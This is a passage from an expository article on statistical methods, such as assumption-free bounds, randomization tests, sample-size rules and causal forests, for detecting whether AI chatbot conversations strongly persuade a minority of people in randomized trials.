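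Ji and colleagues tried this on a trial that offered people in Virginia a free subscription to the *Washington Post* and later checked who had voted. Among 2,400 people, the offer raised turnout by 2.9 percentage points, which could have been chance. They wanted to know what share of those who would otherwise have stayed at home voted because of the offer. Including 43 characteristics of the participants, such as past turnout, cut the width of the range for this share by more than half. Two of the models, used in the ordinary way, gave a share above 15%. Ji and colleagues consider this implausible, since the data did not rule out that the offer had affected nobody.

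### Predictions for one person

Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, use prediction intervals to study what a trial implies for a single participant. A 95% prediction interval is a range that contains the individual effects of at least 95% of people. To be valid here, it must do so under every pairing that fits the data.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the effect on one person is +1 if the chatbot won them over, −1 if it put them off, and 0 if it made no difference. Zhang and Richardson prove that if the share of yes answers in both groups is between 5% and 95%, the only valid 95% interval includes all three values. The shares in the policy trial were 40% and 43%, so its interval can't exclude any of these values for any one person, however many people take part. In the conspiracy trial, the control group's share was 2.4%, so the interval can leave out −1. The conversation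 may have moved a participant below the midpoint or made no difference to whether they crossed it, but it very probably did not keep them above it.

Ratings give similar results. In the example where changes have a standard deviation of 15, any valid 95% interval must include the range from −46 to +52 points, even though the average effect is known to be 3. Adding participants makes the estimate of the average more precise, but it does not shrink this interval towards zero width.

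A narrow prediction interval can also hide rare large effects. Zhang and Richardson simulated a trial with 50,000 people in which a treatment helps 3%, harms 1% and does nothing for the other 96%. The average effect was 2 percentage points and clearly above zero, but the valid 95% prediction interval contained only 0 because more than 95% of people were unaffected. Similarly, if a chatbot completely changed the minds of 3 people in 100, a 95% interval could exclude all of them and still be valid. A safety test for rare large effects should therefore bound the share of people affected rather than predict the effect on a typical person.

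Knowing more about a person can make a prediction about them more or less precise. In another invented trial, 95% of treated people in one group had a good outcome, compared with 5% of the controls, so the treatment must have helped at least 90% of that group. In one quarter of the same group, the shares were 80% and 20%, so the treatment must have helped at least 60% of that quarter. Both statements are true of the groups to which a person in that quarter belongs. Dividing a population into smaller groups can widen the range for one person's group, though it never widens the average range for the whole population.

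### What one assumption did for a study of pawnshop loans

*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an assumption can add. The experiment involved about 4,500 pawnshop clients in Mexico City. Some had the usual loan, which they could repay at any time within three months, while others had to pay in three monthly instalments, with a small fee for paying late. The instalments lowered the average cost of borrowing by 19%, but when other clients could choose between the two contracts, only 11% chose instalments. Most clients might have been right to refuse them if a few gained a great deal and the rest lost a little.

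Using Fan and Park's formula, DiTraglia and colleagues found that instalments lowered the cost for between 28% and 96% of clients. The lower limit relies only on the experiment and is more than twice the share who chose instalments, so some of the people who refused them must have given up savings. Random error in the lower limit is modest, with a 95% interval from 25% to 31%. The correction for clustered outcomes would not change the 28%, but it might reduce the 96% if many clients had exactly the same costs.

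If we assume rank invariance, meaning that everyone keeps their place in the ranking of costs, the range narrows to a single figure of about 90%. But this contract may well violate that assumption, because instalments are meant to help people who would otherwise lose their pawned jewellery. Someone who repays on time instead of losing it overtakes many others in the ranking.

The researchers also estimated average effects for groups of clients with similar survey answers. Only about 1% of the clients who would refuse instalments belonged to groups whose costs would rise on average. The researchers note that this does not mean 99% of these clients would save money, because clients with the same answers may respond differently.

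The three results are compatible, and the 28% is the one a sceptic would have to accept. It is enough for most purposes, because it shows that people's choices were a poor predictor of who would save money.

### How much to assume about persuasion

The most useful assumption in persuasion studies is that nobody moves away from the message, often called "no backlash". Jun and Lee show that, for yes-or-no outcomes, this assumption reduces the range to its lower limit. In the policy example, it implies that exactly 3% of people changed their minds and that the persuasion rate is exactly 5%.

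No backlash also limits large effects on a rating scale. If the average effect is 3 points and nobody has a negative effect, at most 3/40, or 7.5%, of people can have an effect above 40, because a larger share would push the average above 3. A weaker version allows everyone to move away by up to $k$ points. The upper limit is then

$$\frac{3 + k}{40 + k}$$

The next table compares the options for a trial in which changes have a standard deviation of 15 and the average effect is 3.

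| What researchers assume or add | Share with an effect above 40 points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–22% |
| Nothing, but separate limits for each initial rating (evenly spread) | 0–14% |
| Nobody moves away by more than 5 points | 0–18% |
| Nobody moves away at all | 0–7.5% |
| Everyone keeps their rank | 0% |

Researchers have good reason to add such assumptions. The widest limits often depend on strange pairings. For 22% of people to have effects above 40 points while the average stays at 3, the other 78% would have to move away from the chatbot's position by more than 7 points on average. Few researchers would expect that from a polite conversation about tax policy. A range from 0% to 22% is also hard to act on. With reasonable assumptions, researchers can sometimes reach useful conclusions even without an experiment. Jun and Lee (2025) used this approach in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion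 with Monotonicity Assumptions* and found that televised presidential debates have at most a modest effect on voters.

One objection to assuming no backlash is that the assumption itself may determine the result. Ji and colleagues quote the economist Charles Manski's principle that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. They chose not to assume that the free newspaper could only raise turnout, because earlier research had found that media exposure sometimes lowers it. Average results can't rule out backlash either. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) discusses a new school curriculum that, on average, moved students' views in the direction the government wanted or had no clear effect. Some students could still have reacted against a curriculum they found coercive. If so, the estimate that assumes no backlash is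 only a lower limit on the share persuaded.

The table also shows that the 7.5% figure depends heavily on assuming that nobody moves away from the chatbot's position. If people can move away by up to 5 points, the figure rises to 18%, and response noise alone could cause a 5-point difference. To rely on the 7.5%, researchers would have to assume both that the chatbot moves nobody away and that each person's random response errors would have been the same with and without the conversation.

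We already have reason to doubt the strict version for AI persuasion. When Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments, it sometimes argued against the theories instead and lowered people's belief in them. The chatbot probably persuaded many of these people to move away from the position it was told to promote.

The safest practice is therefore to report the limits that need no assumptions first, and then show how much each added assumption narrows the range. An average effect of 3 points does not show whether a chatbot strongly affects a minority of people or nobody. The first claim needs a lower limit above zero on the share strongly affected, and the second needs an upper limit close to zero.

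## Testing for a strongly affected minority, and the sample it takes

Chance affects any limit calculated from a trial's data, because a few unusual people may have landed in one group by luck. A randomization test measures how much of the result luck could explain. It assumes only that a computer assigned people to the groups at random.

### A randomization test with eight people

Suppose eight people rate a claim, have a conversation, and rate it again. Four of them, picked at random, talk with a persuasive chatbot, and the other four chat about an unrelated topic. The rating changes below are invented, and they are extreme so that eight people are enough.

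| Group | Before-and-after changes | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | +44, +48, +55, +62 | 52.25 |
| Unrelated conversation | −4, −2, 0, +3 | −0.75 |

The means differ by 53 points. If the chatbot affected nobody, each person would have shown the same change in either group, and the large changes ended up in the same group only by chance. Only one of the 70 ways to choose four people out of eight gives a difference of 53 points or more, so the P value is 1/70, or 0.014. Larger trials have too many possible assignments to list, so researchers check a random sample of them.

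The same data can test other hypotheses, and the answers differ:

| Hypothesis | In symbols | P value |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot affected nobody | $\tau_i = 0$ for everyone | 0.014 |
| The chatbot affected everyone equally | $\tau_i = \tau$ for everyone, for some $\tau$ | at least 0.77 |
| At most one person had an effect above 40 points | $\tau_i > 40$ for at most one person | 0.07 |

Rejecting "no effect on anyone" shows only that the chatbot affected somebody. The results for these eight people fit the same effect on everyone well, because subtracting 53 from each treated person's change makes the two groups look alike. The effects may well have been large, but nothing suggests that they were limited to a minority. To show that only a minority was strongly affected, a trial needs evidence that some people moved far and that most moved much less.

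### Testing whether everyone moved equally

*Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (Ding, Feller and Miratrix, 2014) presents a test of whether a treatment affects everyone equally. The test would be easy if we knew that any equal effect of the conversation had to be exactly 3 points. We would subtract 3 from every treated person's change, find the largest vertical gap between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves, and see how often random assignment alone produces a gap at least that large.

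Nobody knows the constant. Replacing it with the estimated average effect makes the usual P values for the gap wrong, because that estimate comes from the same data and lines the groups up in a way that the true constant would not. Ding and colleagues simulated trials in which the effect was constant, using a test that should have rejected a constant effect 5% of the time. The test never did so when outcomes were normally distributed, but when outcomes had a long right tail, it did so in 36% of trials with 100 people and 45% of trials with 1,000.

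Their solution is to try every plausible constant. They calculate a 99.9% confidence interval for the average effect, run a separate randomization test for each value in it, and keep the largest P value. They then add 0.001 for the chance that the interval misses the true value:

$$p = \max_{\tau' \in \text{interval}} p(\tau') + 0.001$$

This version rejected a constant effect in 1.9% to 5.0% of the simulated trials, so its false positive rate stayed within the nominal limit. Despite the extra caution, its P value can be close to the one obtained with the true constant. In one simulated trial with 200 people, the P value was 0.16 with the true constant, 0.09 with the estimated one, and 0.17 with the new method.

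Ding and colleagues applied the test to a trial of Head Start, the US preschool programme, using vocabulary scores from 3,586 children. The P value for the hypothesis that the programme affected every child equally was 0.033, or 0.005 after adjusting for the children's background. When they let the effect differ by age, home language and early academic skills, the P value for no further variation was 0.003. The programme therefore helped some children more than others for reasons that these three characteristics did not explain.

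The test can't show what the variation looks like, because it could reject an equal effect both in population B, where 5% of people move by 60 points, and in population C, where everyone moves moderately in one direction or the other. It also isn't especially sensitive to rare large effects. In population B, subtracting the 3-point average from everyone shifts the 95% who never moved, so the largest gap between the curves is near the middle of the distribution rather than in the tail, and it is only about 5.5 percentage points.

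Whether an effect is the same for everyone also depends on the scale. Ding and colleagues prove that if the treated group's distribution is higher throughout, the scale can be stretched so that the difference becomes a constant shift. On a belief scale, going from 90 to 100 may mean something different from going from 50 to 60, so a rejection of equal effects could partly reflect how the researchers measured belief.

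### A lower limit on the number of people strongly affected

*Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) tests the claim that at most $k$ people have an effect above $c$ points. Infinitely many combinations of individual effects fit this claim, so the method finds the one that is hardest to reject. If the data rule out that combination, they also rule out all the others.

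In the eight-person example, setting $c = 40$ and $k = 1$ allows one person an effect of any size and everyone else an effect of at most 40. Subtracting a supposed effect from a treated person's change gives the change that person would have shown without the persuasive conversation. The worst case assigns an unlimited effect to the treated person with the largest change, +62, and an effect of exactly 40 to the other three treated people. After subtraction, the 62 becomes the lowest of all eight values, and the other three treated values become 15, 8 and 4.

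The next step is to rank all eight adjusted values from lowest to highest. The treated people have ranks 1, 6, 7 and 8. Each rank $r$ then gets a score, named after the statistician Stephenson:

$$\phi(r) = \binom{r-1}{s-1}$$

This is the number of groups of $s$ people in which the person at rank $r$ ranks highest. With $s = 3$, the scores for ranks 1 to 8 are 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21, and the treated group's total is 46. Of the 70 possible assignments, 5 give a total of at least 46, so the P value is 0.07. The 70 totals depend only on the ranks, so they are the same for every combination of effects, which makes the worst case easy to calculate.

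Researchers then repeat the test while allowing more and more people to have large effects:

| People allowed an effect above 40 | Ranks of the treated group | Total score | Assignments scoring as high | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 52 | 1 of 70 | 0.014 |
| One | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 46 | 5 of 70 | 0.07 |
| Two | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 36 | 19 of 70 | 0.27 |

At the 90% confidence level, which Caughey and colleagues use in their examples, the data rule out "none" and "one" but not "two", so we infer that at least two of the eight people have an individual effect above 40 points.

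With ordinary ranks ($s = 2$) instead of steep scores, the P value for "one" would be 0.17 and the lower limit would drop to one person. The worst case moves the highest-ranked treated people to the bottom of the ranking, so the test needs to give extra weight to those who remain at the top. In simulations with 120 people, the test with steep scores could detect positive effects even when the average effect was zero or negative, which a comparison of means almost never did.

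Scores that are too steep make the test sensitive to outliers. When Caughey and colleagues added one person with an extreme value regardless of treatment, tests with a very large $s$ lost much of their power. In a persuasion trial, one careless control participant whose response jumps by 90 points could have the same effect. Caughey and colleagues suggest $s = 10$ as a reasonable compromise.

Their limits hold for all thresholds at once, so looking at several requires no correction. For example, they compared 20 shoe workers exposed to benzene, a toxic solvent, with 20 similar people who were not. They concluded with 90% confidence that exposure would damage the chromosomes of at least 15 of the 40, and that for at least 9 it would raise the share of cells with one kind of damage by more than 5 percentage points. This result assumes that the matched groups are as comparable as randomized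 ones.

### Less cautious limits, and a trial of teacher training

The worst case implausibly assumes that everyone with a large effect landed in the treated group, although random assignment would normally put some of them in the control group. With groups of equal size, the method can therefore never show that more than half the participants were affected.

Chen and Li (2024), in *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects*, solve this by applying the limit to the treated group alone. They run the test again with the group labels swapped and the signs reversed to get a limit for the control group, then add the two limits. Each test must use 95% confidence for the sum to have 90% confidence.

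They tried this on a trial with 233 schoolteachers, of whom 164 took a course on teaching electric circuits. The original method showed that at least 88 teachers, or 37.8%, knew more about circuits because of the course or would have if they had taken it. The new method raised this minimum to 52.4%.

The result also depends on $s$. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, reanalysed the same teachers with four values:

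| Score | Teachers who benefited, at least |
|---|---|
| $s = 2$ | 34% |
| $s = 6$ | 52% |
| $s = 10$ | 50% |
| $s = 30$ | 21% |
| All four combined | 50% |

Kim and colleagues put the four statistics on a common scale, take the largest, and compare it with the largest that random assignment alone would produce. This comparison corrects for picking the best result after seeing the data, which would otherwise make false findings more likely. The combined test performs almost as well as the best single choice, and researchers don't have to guess $s$ in advance.

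The 50% is probably still too optimistic, because it treats the teachers as one pool when the trial assigned them to groups separately within seven research sites. *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (Su and Li, 2022) had already extended the method to such designs, which also include persuasion trials that randomize separately for each political issue. Finding the worst case then means dividing the unlimited effects among the sites in the way that most weakens the evidence, and Su and Li give efficient algorithms for this. Kim and colleagues add weights that keep small sites from dropping out of the calculation. Their combined tests, which account for the sites, show that at least 31% or 34% of teachers benefited, depending on how the scores are combined. About a third is the better figure because it matches how the trial was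 run, though it counts any benefit, however small.

### Why a lower limit of zero proves little

Suppose a chatbot reverses the opinions of 2% of people, moving them by 60 points, and has no effect on the rest. Suppose also that response noise in the measured changes has a standard deviation of 15 points. Even with unlimited participants, the lower limit on the share of people with an effect above 20 points would be only 0.6%, and the lower limit for effects above 40 points would be less than 0.01%. The true share is 2% in both cases.

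These are the assumption-free (Makarov) bounds from the previous section. Du and Li (2026) show in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* that when a randomization test uses the largest gap between the distributions, its confidence limits are exactly those bounds with an allowance for sampling error.

In a trial of ordinary size, the lower limit on the share of this population with effects above 40 points would therefore usually be zero, as it would if the chatbot had affected nobody. The upper limit, about 20% without further assumptions, would not show whether anyone was affected that strongly either.

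### How many participants a trial needs

Researchers can detect such a minority more easily by comparing the share of people in each group who made large jumps, as in tail subtraction. The calculations below use the same population and assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the two-sided 5% significance level.

The average effect is 2% of 60, or 1.2 points. The variance of the changes is 225 in the control group and 295.6 in the treated group, where the minority adds $0.02 \times 0.98 \times 60^2$. Comparing means then requires

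$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (295.6 + 225)}{1.2^2} \approx 2{,}840 \text{ people per group}$$

Counting people who rise by more than 35 points is much more efficient. Noise alone takes 0.98% of the control group that far, compared with 2.87% of the treated group. With $p_1$ and $p_0$ for these shares,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)\big]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2} \approx 830 \text{ people per group}$$

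The advantage depends on the cutoff and on how far the minority moves:

| Comparison | People per group if 2% move 60 points | People per group if 2% move 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 2,840 | 5,900 |
| Share rising more than 20 points | 4,300 | 5,250 |
| Share rising more than 35 points | 830 | 1,600 |
| Share rising more than 45 points | 530 | 1,450 |
| Share rising more than 60 points | 780 | 4,450 |

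At a cutoff of 20 points, noise produces so many jumps that counting them can be worse than comparing means. Of the cutoffs in the table, 45 points (three standard deviations of noise) works best. Real trials need somewhat more than 530 people per group. At that size, researchers would expect about ten large jumps in the treated group and one in the control group, and a test suited to such small counts needs roughly 20% more participants. If 2% of participants answer at random, the 530 rises to about 720.

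If the chatbot moved everyone by 1.2 points instead of strongly affecting a minority, counting rises above 35 points would take about 32,000 people per group, while comparing means would take about 2,450. A trial that reports both comparisons covers both a uniform shift and a strongly affected minority.

The example of population C shows that an excess of large jumps doesn't prove that any individual effect was large, but a stricter comparison can. If nobody has an effect above 20 points, anyone who rises by more than 65 after the persuasive conversation would have risen by more than 45 without it. So researchers can compare the share of the treated group that rose by more than 65 with the share of the control group that rose by more than 45. In the example these shares are 0.74% and 0.13%, and a trial needs about 1,900 people per group to detect the difference.

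Proving effects above 40 points in this way would take around 400,000 people per group, even ignoring the ends of the scale. Measuring beliefs more precisely would help far more than recruiting more people. If the noise had a standard deviation of 7.5 instead of 15, about 1,900 people per group would be enough. Averaging four equally noisy questions about the same belief would halve the noise in this way, as long as the errors in the four answers were unrelated.

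### Choosing the threshold in advance

All these figures assume that the researchers chose one cutoff before seeing the results. Researchers who test several cutoffs can guard against false findings by dividing the 5% significance level among the tests. Testing five cutoffs at 1% each raises the required sample from 830 to about 1,240 people per group.

The control groups of earlier trials are a good basis for choosing the cutoff, because they show how large a shift noise rarely produces. Researchers should also decide in advance how to treat dropouts and people who start too near the end of the scale to reach the cutoff. The limits of Caughey and colleagues hold for every threshold, so they give researchers more freedom, but researchers still have to fix $s$ beforehand or use the combined test.

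### When a trial finds no cases

Sometimes nobody in the treated group makes a large jump. If the true share of such people is $p$, the chance of seeing none among $n$ treated participants is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 treated people and no cases, the upper limit is 0.3%, or one in 333. The trial can't exclude a rate of one in 500, because at that rate there would be a 13.5% chance of seeing no cases. Excluding one in 500 takes about 1,500 treated people, and excluding one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The control group doesn't count towards $n$, so a trial of 1,000 people split evenly between two groups can only exclude rates above one in 167.

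The rule also assumes that every affected person shows up as a case. Suppose researchers look for rises of at least 60 points. Noise alone almost never produces a rise that large, but it puts about half the people with a 60-point effect below the cutoff, which doubles the limit to $6/n$. People who start above 40 can't rise by 60 points, so they don't count towards $n$. If 400 of 1,000 treated people start at 40 or below and none of them rises by 60 points, the chatbot could still have an effect that large on 1.5% of people who start that low.

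## What subgroup analyses reveal and miss

A trial can show that some people's beliefs moved much further than others' without identifying those people. To identify them, researchers usually group participants by a characteristic measured before the conversation, such as age, politics or trust in AI, and estimate the average effect in each group. This only works if people who share that characteristic respond similarly.

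### How much of the variation lies between groups

Let $X_i$ be the characteristics that researchers measured for person $i$. The subgroup effect, also called the conditional average treatment effect, is the mean individual effect among people with the same characteristics $x$:

$$\tau(x) = \text{mean}(\tau_i \mid X_i = x)$$

A trial can estimate it by subtracting the control mean from the treated mean within the group, because random assignment makes the two sides comparable there too. The variance of the individual effects then splits into two parts:

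$$\text{Var}(\tau_i) = \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\tau(X_i)\big)}_{\text{between subgroups}} + \underbrace{\text{mean}\big(\text{Var}(\tau_i \mid X_i)\big)}_{\text{within subgroups}}$$

Comparing subgroup averages can only uncover the part between subgroups. In population B, where 5% of people move by 60 points and the rest do not move, the total variance is 171. How much of it lies between subgroups depends on where the 5% are:

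| Where the strongly affected 5% are | Subgroup effects | Variance between | Variance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all measured groups | 3 in every group | 0 | 171 |
| 8% of the half who trust AI, 2% of the other half | 4.8 and 1.2 | 3 | 168 |
| All in one identifiable tenth of the population | 30 and 0 | 81 | 90 |

If the 5% are spread evenly, one in twenty people reverses their opinion among the young, the old, conservatives and heavy users of AI alike. The average effect in every subgroup is then 0.05 × 60, or 3 points, just as in population A, and adding participants would not change that. Even in the second row, where people who trust AI are four times as likely to reverse their opinion, trust accounts for only 2% of the variance.

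Variation in effects within subgroups is harder to measure. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) shows that, like the overall variation, it depends on the unknown correlation between a person's outcomes with and without treatment. Comparing the spread of changes in the treated and control groups can still give a warning. If the 5% are distributed evenly across subgroups, the subgroup averages are identical, but changes vary more among treated than control participants in every subgroup.

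### How a causal forest works

Researchers can compare a few groups by hand, but twenty characteristics form far more combinations than a study has participants. A causal forest is a machine-learning method that searches for the combinations associated with larger or smaller persuasion effects.

The program draws a random subsample of participants and divides it in two, using one half to form groups and the other to estimate effects. In the first half, it tries many ways of splitting people by one characteristic, such as being under 40 or rating their trust in AI above 60. It estimates the effect on each side and keeps the split with the highest score:

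$$\frac{n_L\, n_R}{n^2}\,\big(\hat\tau_L - \hat\tau_R\big)^2$$

Here $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of people on the two sides, $n$ is their total, and $\hat\tau_L$ and $\hat\tau_R$ are the estimated effects. Suppose the effect is 5 points for people with high trust in AI and 1 point for people with low trust, and 3.5 points for younger people and 2.5 points for older people. If all these groups are equally large, the scores are 4 for trust and 0.25 for age, so the program splits by trust. It then keeps splitting each side until the groups are small, and the result is called a tree.

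A slightly different sample can produce a very different tree, so the program grows thousands of them from different subsamples. To estimate the effect for one profile, say a 30-year-old with high trust in AI, it follows that profile down every tree and finds the participants who end up in the same final group. People who often do so receive a large weight $\alpha_i(x)$. In a randomized trial, the estimate is roughly the difference between two weighted means of the before-and-after changes $d_i$:

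$$\hat\tau(x) \approx \frac{\sum_{\text{treated}} \alpha_i(x)\, d_i}{\sum_{\text{treated}} \alpha_i(x)} - \frac{\sum_{\text{control}} \alpha_i(x)\, d_i}{\sum_{\text{control}} \alpha_i(x)}$$

The software produces an estimate for every participant, but each estimate is the average effect for the subgroup with that participant's profile, not an individual effect. Two people with the same profile get the same estimate even if one reversed their opinion and the other did not change theirs.

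Researchers also report each characteristic's importance, which reflects how often and how early the trees split on it. Importance doesn't show the direction of the relationship. It also tends to be higher for characteristics with many possible values, such as age, because they offer more places to split.

### The forest in the 2024 conspiracy trial

Costello and colleagues used causal forests with 100,000 trees in their 2024 trial of debunking conversations. The estimated subgroup effects ranged from −20.5 to −6.6 points. In Study 1, the most important characteristics were age, trust in generative AI and general belief in conspiracy theories. Study 2 also measured trust in institutions, which ranked first, followed by trust in AI, age and how important the theory was to the person.

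They also fitted an ordinary regression with all the characteristics at once. Only the two kinds of trust consistently predicted larger effects, so the finding about trust is more secure than the one about age.

The conversation seems to have worked even in groups that one might expect to resist. The median estimate was −9.7 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their beliefs, and −9.8 among those with minimal trust in AI. Some estimates in the first group were as small as −4.5 points, which is outside the overall range. This may be because only Study 2 measured importance, so that analysis needed a separate forest.

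A forest estimates each person's effect partly from similar people's data, which can pull estimates for unusual groups towards the average. For the 5% of participants with the strongest general belief in conspiracy theories, the forest's median estimate was −15.4 points, close to Study 1's average effect of −16.8. A separate analysis of roughly the top 10% gave a reduction of only 9.1 points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 15.4. The forest may therefore have overestimated how much the most conspiratorial participants changed their beliefs.

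Costello and colleagues concluded that the conversation reduced belief across all subgroups, but that conclusion covers only the groups the forest could form. In Study 2, 1.2% of participants, or about 19 people, had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. The conversation increased their belief by an estimated 6.5 points, although the interval was extremely wide. Belief in the most implausible theories fell by 16.3 points. The researchers do not list a theory's truth among the characteristics used in the forest, so its profiles mix people who had good reason to keep their belief with people who did not.

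Some people's beliefs may not have fallen, even though the average fell in every subgroup. If belief fell by 60 points in everyone who responded and didn't change in anyone else, an average effect of −6.6 would require 11% of the subgroup to respond, and an effect of −20.5 would require 34%. All of the forest's estimates could therefore come from a population in which most people in every subgroup did not change their belief.

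### Forests and ceiling effects in the election trials

Lin and colleagues fitted exploratory forests to data from their Canadian and Polish election trials, using up to 19 characteristics such as income, belief in God and everyday use of AI. They chose the important characteristics in one part of the data and estimated the effects in another. In Canada, trust in AI was the most important characteristic, and effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. In Poland, age was the most important, and effects were smaller among older people.

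The subgroup plots show the effect against one characteristic at a time, with all the others held at their median. They are easy to read but describe a hypothetical person who is typical in every other way. They could miss most of the effect if the chatbots had strongly affected only young people who also trusted AI and had little interest in politics.

In the US trial, splitting participants by their initial likelihood of voting shows what a simple subgroup analysis can reveal. Participants rated this likelihood from 0 to 100. The table gives the difference in voting likelihood between supporters who talked with a chatbot arguing for their own candidate and those whose chatbot argued for the opponent.

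| Participants | All | Started below 100 | Started at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Harris supporters | 2.1 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

The median supporter had already chosen 100, the top of the scale. The overall effect of about 2 points therefore averages a larger effect on people who started below 100 with almost none on those already there. But this doesn't show that the people below 100 were more suggestible, since the scale could not record any increase among those at 100.

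The comparable figures from Canada are weaker evidence because they are before-and-after changes. After talking with the pro-Carney chatbot, Carney supporters who had started below 100 rose by 5.4 points, while those who had started at 100 fell by 1.2. Regression to the mean could explain some of both changes. The US comparison avoids this problem because it compares two randomly assigned groups with the same starting range.

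In the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the referees Nai and Vargiu suggested leaving out people who already gave the chatbot's candidate the highest possible rating. Rand and his co-authors instead pointed to their separate results for initial supporters and opponents. Those results are a good way to see whether opponents move, since they started far from the top of the scale. But most supporters started at or very near the top, which leaves their response largely unmeasured.

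Another referee asked for an analysis of the people who had crossed the midpoint from one candidate to the other. Rand and his colleagues answered with the effects on vote choice. These are net differences between groups, so they do not establish how many individuals switched because of the chatbot.

### False positives and exaggerated differences

The more subgroups researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. If nineteen characteristics have no relation to the effect and the tests are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one test will be significant at the 5% level.

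One referee of the election paper objected that it included more than 40 outcome models without correcting for multiple testing and presented the forest results as confirmed. Rand and his colleagues then labelled the forests exploratory and added q-values. If a finding has a q-value of 0.05, about 5% of the findings at least as strong as it are likely to be false.

Most conclusions held after the correction, but one subgroup difference was no longer significant. In an experiment about legalizing psychedelics, the chatbot had moved strong opponents by 14.8 points and strong supporters by 5.6, each relative to a control group. The researchers removed a sentence about what this difference might mean. The analysis included only 99 strong opponents, so even a difference this large could easily have been partly due to chance.

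Chance also inflates the estimate for whichever group appears most responsive. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone by exactly 3 points, response noise has a standard deviation of 15 points, and researchers divide 2,000 participants into 20 equal subgroups. Each subgroup has 50 treated and 50 control participants, so the standard error of its estimated effect is 3 points. On average, the most responsive group will appear to move by 8.6 points, nearly three times the true effect, and the least responsive will appear to move 2.6 points away from the chatbot's position.

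Researchers can remove this exaggeration by choosing the most responsive group in one part of the data and estimating its effect in the held-out part, which doesn't share the lucky errors that made the group stand out. In this example, the average estimate in the held-out data would be 3. To check a whole forest, they can sort the held-out participants by predicted effect and test whether those with larger predictions show larger differences between treatment and control. Costello and colleagues checked their forest with the software's calibration test and report strong evidence that effects differed between subgroups (t = 4.97).

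Held-out participants still come from the same trial, with the same topic and AI. Trust in AI is a more convincing predictor because it appears in the two conspiracy studies and in the Canadian election trial. Rand and his colleagues also report that effects across their experiments were smaller among more politically involved people, and they found no clear role for gender, education or race. The chatbots still had significant effects on people with low trust in AI and on those with high political involvement. However, the studies did not randomly assign trust in AI, so raising it would not necessarily make someone easier to persuade.

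Small trials can miss real differences between subgroups. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK either talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism or recorded their own views. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. A chatbot that defended "not far enough" moved opinions 0.96 points in that direction, and one that defended "too far" moved them 0.38 points the other way. The effects did not differ significantly by age or gender.

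This is weak evidence that the effects were equal. The standard error of the largest effect was 0.16, so the standard error of a difference between men and women would be about 0.32. The trial could reliably detect only differences of around 0.9 points or more, almost as large as the largest effect. Frantzi and colleagues did find that initial opinion mattered. When the chatbot defended "not far enough", people shifted a further 0.25 points for each additional point towards "too far" in their first rating. The pattern was similar but weaker when the chatbot had no assigned position, and there was no clear pattern when it defended "too far". People who disagreed with the chatbot also had more room to move towards it.

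### What subgroup effects imply about the most affected individuals

Kallus studies policies that help people on average but may harm some of them. Suppose officials want to know the average effect on the worst-affected 10%. They can't identify these people, because nobody's individual effect is observable. They can estimate the average effect on the 10% who belong to the worst-affected subgroups. Kallus proves that the worst-affected individuals always fare at least as badly:

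$$\text{mean effect on the worst-affected individuals} \;\le\; \text{mean effect on the worst-affected subgroups}$$

Both sides refer to the same share of the population. If we could sort people by their individual effects, the bottom 10% would have the lowest average effect of any 10%. Choosing people by subgroup is another way to pick 10%, so it can't give a lower average.

For strong persuasion, the inequality reverses. The 5% of individuals who moved furthest must have moved at least as far, on average, as the 5% in the most responsive subgroups. In population B, the 5% who moved furthest each moved 60 points. If they are spread evenly over all groups, the subgroup effects show only that they moved at least 3 points on average, but this lower bound rises to 30 if they all belong to one identifiable tenth of the population.

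A large subgroup effect is therefore evidence of large individual effects, but finding only small subgroup effects is not evidence that there are none. Kallus's method of estimating the limit stays valid even when a forest estimates the subgroup effects badly, so those errors don't create false evidence of harm. Applying the method to a hypothetical change in French job-search counselling showed a small average benefit alongside a negative effect on a substantial part of the population.

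To limit how far the most affected individuals moved, researchers need to know how much people within a subgroup differ. Suppose every subgroup effect is 3 points and the individual effects within each subgroup have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$. For the share $\alpha$ of people who moved furthest, Kallus's results then imply

$$\text{mean effect on those who moved furthest} \;\le\; 3 + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

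For the top 5%, the limit is about $3 + 4.36\sigma$. In Population B, $\sigma$ is 13.1, so the limit is 60 points, exactly the size of its large effects. But $\sigma$ depends on the unknown correlation between a person's changes with and without the conversation. If the changes have a standard deviation of 15 in both groups, a correlation of 0.99 gives a limit of 12 points, while a correlation of 0.9 gives 32. Evidence that all subgroups responded equally would not help to choose between these correlations.

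### The case for uniform effects

Some political scientists think that persuasion affects different people in much the same way. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) uses randomized trials to argue that people on both sides of politics update their views in the direction of new information, and that backfire is rare or nonexistent. In a note accompanying a draft of the book, Coppock makes the stronger claim that everyone moves in the same direction by about the same amount.

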